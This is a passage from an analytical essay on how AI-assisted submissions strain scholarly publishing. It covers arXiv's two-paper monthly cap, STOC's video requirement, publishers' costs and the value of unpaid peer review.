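It is hard to tell how common any of this is, because people rarely write blog posts about competent papers that arrive for review in the normal way. Turner's account shows that journals do turn papers away for this reason, but not how often. Journals on ScholarOne handle nearly four million submissions a year, so even if only one in 10,000 got a letter like his, there would be nearly 400 such letters.

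In *The unwritten and the unread*, law professor Matthew Sag recalls reading 60 to 80 submissions in a year for two academic roundtables, one on copyright and one on law and AI. Only one struck him as pure AI slop. Many others showed what he took to be signs of AI drafting, which he meant as a criticism. People who apply to a small scholarly meeting probably take more care than the average author, so journals may well receive a larger share of slop. But his experience suggests that much of the extra work comes from papers that are neither worthless nor plainly good. Like Wexler, Sag finds poor papers harder to spot than they used to be.

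### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited every submitter, in every subject, to two submissions per calendar month. This is better evidence of strain than an editor's complaint, because a rule that inconveniences honest authors is harder to adopt than a complaint is to make.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, she explained, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. The new rule replaces their discretion with a number. Its main terms are:

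- Rejected papers count towards the two, because moderators have spent time on them.
- Papers that authors withdraw before arXiv announces them don't count.
- Only the person who submits a paper uses up an allowance. Co-authors keep theirs.
- Nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. 闻乐 (2026) notes that this part dates from 2024.

The growth that prompted the rule came later than one might expect. The table combines arXiv's counts with a count for November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, from *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). The growth rates are calculated from these counts.

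| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9.5% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions to arXiv grew about as fast in ChatGPT's first two years as they had before, but their annual growth rate then quadrupled. If the rate had stayed at 10%, arXiv would have received about 24,900 papers in September 2026, some 15,500 fewer than it did. Single months are a rough guide, but the timing suggests that the arrival of chatbots mattered less than the more capable models and agents that came later. The timing also fits the steep rise in invented references from mid-2024 and the jump in submissions to ScholarOne journals in early 2026.

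Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to the other categories roughly doubled. The boom in AI as a field must account for part of the sixfold growth, but it is a weaker explanation for the doubling elsewhere.

About 300 volunteer moderators check that papers submitted to arXiv meet minimum standards. September's submissions came to about 135 per moderator and generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, he said, good papers can wait "days or weeks". This is one of the more direct reports of AI slowing publication. ArXiv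 hasn't published its median waiting times, which would show how many papers the delays affect.

The cap follows several narrower rules besides the stricter endorsement requirement. ArXiv restricted review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In May 2026 it introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. A suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a leftover LLM instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. A cap is much easier to enforce because arXiv can count submissions automatically, without having to prove how an author wrote a paper.

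### Objections to the cap

Prachee Avasthi, a biologist who has long promoted preprints, published a detailed critique of the cap the next day. Avasthi (2026) argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. The cap instead affects a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters or anyone with a conference deadline. A moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, which may discourage people from submitting unusual work.

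She also points out how easily a paper mill could rotate its submitters. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger who accepts the reasons for the cap, expects large collaborations to do the same. Ten co-authors who take turns can post 20 papers a month. This loophole weakens the case for the cap, because organised abusers can continue, and the case against it, because most of the laboratories Avasthi worries about can have somebody else submit. The rule restricts people who work alone the most, whether they produce slop or good research. ArXiv hasn't reported how many people used to exceed two papers a month, so it is impossible to say how much work the cap will save.

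Avasthi's deeper objection is that arXiv has made the pace of sharing science depend on how much time its volunteers have. A scientist working with AI agents may go from question to result in days, and she thinks small or negative results belong on a preprint server even if they would make a thin paper. She notes that submissions also doubled between 2016 and 2024 without any panic. But the latest doubling took two years, while the earlier one took eight, which gave arXiv time to recruit moderators.

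She would rather have software do the moderating. Authors would link their claims to raw data, code and a record of what the AI did, and programs would check whether the statistics could be recomputed from the data. Papers with these records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait. This is a better long-term plan than a cap, at least for research that leaves digital records. It would help less with philosophy or pure theory, and arXiv would still need a way to cope until the software was built.

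Cutts, a science journalist, sides with arXiv, partly because publishing papers isn't the same as making progress. ArXiv's measure is also milder than that of OSF Preprints, a general preprint server, which suspended submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

### STOC's limit of five papers and its video

STOC, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, set its new rules before its own submissions surged. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* cites increases of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences, and 60,000 submissions to ICLR, three times the previous year's number. The programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for STOC 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, so submissions doubled despite the new rules.

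The committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three reviews and members wrote all of them, each member's load would have risen from 24 reviews to 50. In practice, members also recruit outside reviewers, who come from the same small field.

The committee was also concerned that AI tools now help people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Such authors can't answer questions after a talk, which defeats one purpose of a conference. Newcomers may also not know how high STOC's standard is. The conference used to rely on authors to hold back papers that had no chance. Bergstrom and Gross put the same self-screening at the centre of their model.

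STOC's call for papers limits each author to five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, disclose substantive use of AI and post each paper on arXiv before the deadline. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author has to present it on camera, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

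The video requirement is a clever response to how easy writing has become, because it brings back some work that an LLM can't fully take over. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, but one who doesn't has to learn it first or risk reading from a script. The requirement takes time from everyone, though. If a plain recording takes three hours to prepare, 1,665 of them take about 5,000 hours. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier STOC, which she enjoyed, but the new rules don't require polish. Authors with a disability or a fear of cameras may find even a plain recording hard, and they can request an exception.

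The STOC and arXiv rules also conflict. Someone who finished five papers in October 2026 could post only two on arXiv that month and two more on 1 or 2 November, before STOC's deadline, so a co-author would have to post the fifth.

ICLR chose limits that affect established researchers much less than newcomers. Its 2027 rules allow 20 papers per author but only one by "new authors", people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. ICLR's organisers acknowledge strong feelings on both sides. The rule has some basis, because audits of preprints found that newcomers were more likely to have invented references. But it also restricts talented students who are just starting out, while an established author can still submit up to 20 weak papers.

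### People who welcome AI

Some organisations that are limiting submissions because of AI are also adopting it. Before STOC 2026, members of the programme committee offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini and designed to check mathematical rigour. Woodruff explains in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that using the tool was optional and that the committee would never see the results. If an author finds a broken proof this way, a reviewer doesn't have to. For STOC 2027, reviewers may also use LLMs if the authors consent. Making submissions public helped here, because giving an LLM a public paper doesn't breach confidentiality.

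The philosopher Peter Singer, who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, goes further. In an essay reposted by Your Democracy as *why reject the best*, he asks what a journal would lose by publishing an AI-written paper that met its standards and disclosed its origins. Munger takes a similar position, and is editing a special issue on the assumption that authors will use AI at every stage, provided that they verify the output and that it is good. These editors' objection is to bad papers, and on that they hardly differ from Wexler.

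Reports of time saved need the same caution as complaints. Bresnahan describes a randomised study in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on familiar tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. In three other experiments, with 4,867 developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, so AI can save time. But people may misjudge whether it has saved them time, and a reviewer who thinks an LLM took an hour off a report could be wrong if they didn't time the work.

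## What publishing costs and who pays for the extra checking

If AI has made publishing more expensive, publishers' accounts should show the extra cost, or editors and reviewers should be working more unpaid hours. The accounts of two of the largest publishers don't show this extra cost.

### Publishers' accounts

Springer Nature publishes more than 3,000 journals, including *Nature*. The table combines figures from the company's *Combined Group Management Report* for 2025 with 2024 counts from Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. Costs are the research division's revenue minus its adjusted operating profit.

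| Springer Nature's research division | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | +35% |
| Articles published | 482,000 | 539,000 | +12% |
| Costs | €974 million | €1,031 million | +6% |
| Cost per submission | €424 | €333 | −22% |
| Cost per published article | €2,022 | €1,912 | −5% |
| Profit margin | 31.7% | 32.1% | +0.4 points |

The fall in cost per submission is weak evidence, because quick desk rejections pull the average down. Cost per published article is a better test, and it fell by 5% even before adjusting for inflation. The €1,912 figure overstates the cost of a journal article because the division also sells books and databases, but the direction of change is probably right.

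That is evidence against Thorp's claim, but only for this publisher's own spending. It isn't conclusive, because a publisher that grows by 12% can spread its fixed costs over more articles. The cost per article might have fallen further without AI-written submissions.

Springer Nature has 75 people dedicated to research integrity. At the company's average staff cost of about €74,000, they would cost €5.5 million a year, or about €10 per published article. Hundreds of colleagues support them, but the company doesn't report how many hours they spend on this work. Even ten times that amount would be only about 5% of the cost of an article.

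Springer Nature also reports spending €188 million on technology, "including research integrity". This is almost certainly one year's spending. One passage describes it as the total since 2021, but the company's earlier report, *Advancing Knowledge*, gives more than €173 million for 2023 alone. The money also pays for websites and submission systems, and the company doesn't say how much goes on checking.

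Springer Nature's claims about AI are mostly about how much work its tools do. *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026) reports that nearly 60 tools assisted with 1.5 million papers in 2025 and identified 25,000 with problems such as altered images or fake references. Those 25,000 amount to more than 300 papers for each dedicated integrity employee, so editors and other staff must deal with many of them. The company doesn't say how many were false alarms or how many hours people spent on them.

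In the *Financial Results FY 2025 Conference Call* (2026), Springer Nature's chief executive, Frank Vrancken Peeters, said that automated typesetting had handled over 3 million pages at a "dramatically lower" cost per page than in 2023, but he gave no amount. When an analyst asked how much more the company's AI tools could save, the finance chief, Alexandra Dambeck, answered with a forecast for the whole company's profit margin.

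Springer Nature's results for the first nine months of 2026 show no squeeze on profits either. Sales grew 6.3% and adjusted operating profit grew nearly 8%, excluding currency effects and changes in the businesses it owns, according to trend.at's *Springer Nature wird noch etwas optimistischer* (2026).

Elsevier, which RELX's *Corporate Responsibility* credits with more than 795,000 articles in 2025, has done similarly well. The margin in RELX's scientific and medical division, which includes Elsevier, rose from 37.4% to 38.1% that year, according to RELX's *Results 2025* (2026). RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, submissions grew by more than 20% and published articles by 7%, while the division's underlying revenue grew 6% and its profit 8%. Since profit grew faster than revenue, costs must have grown by less than 6%. But databases and similar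 tools bring in about 40% of the division's revenue, and savings there could hide rising costs at the journals.

RELX's finance chief, Nick Luff, said internal use of generative AI was one reason profits were growing faster than revenue. He was talking about the whole group, which also sells legal and insurance data, so his remark is weak evidence about peer review. Executives also want to show investors that they have costs under control, which is the opposite of an editor's incentive when asking for funds.

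Large publishers can absorb the cost of new checks more easily than small ones. A screening system with a fixed price of $20,000 a year would cost less than a cent per submission at Springer Nature's volume, but $40 per submission at a scientific society that receives 500 papers a year. Margins can therefore be higher at the largest companies even while costs rise at a society's journal, or at *Science*.

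### Why a higher price doesn't prove a higher cost

The price that authors and libraries pay can change independently of the publisher's costs. If a journal raises its author charge from €2,000 to €2,200 while better software cuts its costs from €1,400 to €1,300 per paper, authors pay 10% more and the publisher's profit per paper rises from €600 to €900. A journal can also keep its price the same and accept a lower profit when checking becomes more expensive.

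Springer Nature's average author charge is just over €2,000, and fewer than 5% of its journals charge more than $5,000. If authors shifted towards those expensive journals, the average price they paid would rise even if no journal changed its charges or did more checking.

Many universities instead sign agreements that cover both reading and publishing. On the conference call, an analyst asked Vrancken Peeters whether universities were demanding lower prices now that AI had made the company more efficient. He replied that libraries always press for lower prices, but that these agreements shift attention from the price per article to the number of articles. If he is right, universities won't automatically share in the savings from AI.

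Universities may pay more because of AI. Vrancken Peeters said that AI, along with growth in countries such as China and India, was already increasing the number of articles. If a university pays €2,000 per paper and its researchers publish 1,120 papers instead of 1,000, its bill rises by €240,000, even though the cost and price of a paper haven't changed.

AI also brings in revenue by keeping rejected papers within the company. When a paper doesn't fit one Springer Nature journal, the company's software suggests another to the authors. Vrancken Peeters credited the software with more than one percentage point of growth in published articles in 2025. One point is about 4,800 articles, which would bring in nearly €10 million if each earned the average charge, more than the estimated pay of the 75 integrity staff.

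### What reviewers' time is worth

The best-known estimate of reviewers' unpaid work, *A billion-dollar donation*, uses data from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. It values an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, the average for a postdoctoral researcher and a professor. At that rate, the 3.6 million reviews it attributes to the United States were worth $1.51 billion, or an average of $415 for six hours' work on each review.

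| Country | Hourly value | Reviews | Total value | Value per published article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.25 | 3.64 million | $1.51 billion | $2,111 |
| China | $33.26 | 3.14 million | $627 million | $1,014 |
| United Kingdom | $57.21 | 1.14 million | $391 million | $1,744 |

The last column is calculated from the estimate's other figures and assumes that all of an article's reviewers come from the country in that row. The estimate assigns every country 5.1 reviews per article it publishes, including reviews of rejected papers. The estimate therefore can't show whether researchers in one country review more than their share.

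Springer Nature's costs are €1,912 per article, or about $2,160. If reviewers' unpaid time were added, it would make up about half of the total at American wages and about a third at Chinese wages. The true unpaid share is probably higher, because the publisher's figure includes books and databases, the reviewers' figure leaves out volunteer editors, and wages have risen since 2020.

The value of this time depends on how many papers editors send out for review. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, desk-rejects 60 and gets 2.5 reviews for each of the other 40. At six hours per review and $70 an hour, reviewers give 600 hours, worth $42,000. If submissions rise by 30% and the journal sends out the same share, reviewers give 780 hours, worth $54,600. To keep reviewing time at 600 hours, editors must desk-reject 90 of the 130 papers. If each desk rejection takes half an hour, the 30 extra rejections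 add 15 hours of work for editors, who are often volunteers too.

Something like this seems to have happened on ScholarOne, where editors sent twice as many invitations in 2024 as in 2018 but secured about the same number of reviews. The six-hour estimate excludes the time spent reading and declining those invitations. There is also no comparable estimate for 2026, when reviewers may spend more time checking references, or less time writing because an LLM drafts the report.

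Unpaid work can grow without slowing a journal. Brian Cody, who runs the journal-software company Scholastica, said in its *Managing More Submissions in the Age of AI* that a journal may keep its decision times steady only because its staff and editors are taking time from other projects or are constantly stressed. Scholastica sells software to relieve that pressure, but Cody also advises journals to ask people about their workload, which would cost almost nothing.

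### When AI tools lower the cost of a paper

The cost of checking one published paper can be written as:

*cost = submissions × (staff time + software fee) + reviews × hours per review × hourly value*

In this illustration, a journal receives five submissions and five reviewers' reports for each paper it publishes. Each report takes six hours, valued at $70 an hour. The reviewing figures roughly follow the 2020 estimate, and the rest are invented. Before the journal buys AI tools, its staff spend 15 minutes screening each submission, at $48 an hour. For each published paper, screening costs the journal $60 and reviewing is worth $2,100, for a total of $2,160. The total leaves out editors' time and production.

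The journal then buys tools for $6 per submission. The tools check for faults that nobody checked for before, so staff time rises to 20 minutes. Each later row of the table changes one input from this starting case, and the last column compares the result with the same journal without tools.

| Case with AI tools | Journal pays | Reviewers' time | Total | Effect of tools on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
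| Starting case | $110 | $2,100 | $2,210 | +$50 |
| Software is free | $80 | $2,100 | $2,180 | +$20 |
| Staff cost $96 an hour | $190 | $2,100 | $2,290 | +$70 |
| 19 submissions per published paper | $418 | $2,100 | $2,518 | +$190 |
| Staff need only 5 minutes per submission | $50 | $2,100 | $2,150 | −$10 |
| Each review takes 30 minutes less | $110 | $1,925 | $2,035 | −$125 |
| Four reviews are enough | $110 | $1,680 | $1,790 | −$370 |

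Cheaper software makes little difference to the total cost, because even free tools raise it if staff spend longer on each submission than before. Savings on screening alone would cover the cost of the tools only if staff spent less than 7.5 minutes on each submission, half the previous time.

Saving reviewers' time is much more effective. In the starting case, the tools break even if they shorten each review by about nine minutes, for example by catching missing data before a reviewer has to ask for it. A journal as selective as *Science*, with 19 submissions per published paper, would need to save about 33 minutes per review to break even.

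In the last two rows, the total falls, but the journal still pays $50 more than before it bought the tools. An editor-in-chief could truthfully report that AI had made publishing more expensive, even though reviewers gained far more than the journal spent.

Testing this on a real journal would take figures that no publisher appears to have released:

- spending on integrity checks per submission, before and after LLMs
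- staff minutes per flagged paper, and the share of flags that are false
- fees for screening software
- hours worked by volunteer editors and reviewers
- savings from AI, after subtracting the cost of buying and supervising it

*Building trust at scale*, from Springer Nature, claims that AI has reduced the burden on reviewers. Outsiders could check this claim if they had the average hours spent per review before and after the company introduced its tools.

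### Submission fees and paid review

When a journal charges authors only after accepting a paper, the fees from accepted papers also pay for checking the rejected ones. A submission fee would spread that cost over everyone who submits. In the illustration's starting case, a $22 fee would cover the journal's screening, and a $442 fee would also pay the reviewers.

The small fee would pay for checks but probably wouldn't deter many people, since $22 is little to spend for a chance at publication. The large fee would deter more weak submissions, but also good ones from authors without grants. An author rejected by two journals who then tries a third would pay $66 in small fees or $1,326 in large ones. The evidence on these effects comes mostly from models, such as those of economics journals and submission quotas, and a model can't show how many good authors a particular fee would turn away.

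Waivers are the usual answer to that objection. In 2025, Springer Nature's fully open-access journals waived more than €22 million in charges for authors in low- and lower-middle-income countries, equal to about 11,000 articles at the average charge. Country-based waivers don't help unfunded researchers in rich countries, though the company says it also considers authors elsewhere who can show that they lack funds. With submission fees, staff would have to assess such requests even for papers the journal then rejects, adding to the kind of work the fee is supposed to pay for.

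Paying reviewers would turn their unpaid work into an expense for the publisher. In a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, about 53% of researchers offered $250 agreed to review, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and the paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. At those rates, a journal that invited 100 people would spend $13,250 to get five more reviewers, or $2,650 for each extra one, because it would also be paying the 48 who would have reviewed for nothing.

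At 5.1 reviews per published article, the same payment across Springer Nature's journals would cost about €600 million a year, more than the research division's 2025 profit of €486 million. The company would have to raise prices, send fewer papers to review or use fewer reviewers. If it raised author charges to cover the whole amount, the average charge would rise by more than half, and authors without funding would again be the first to drop out.
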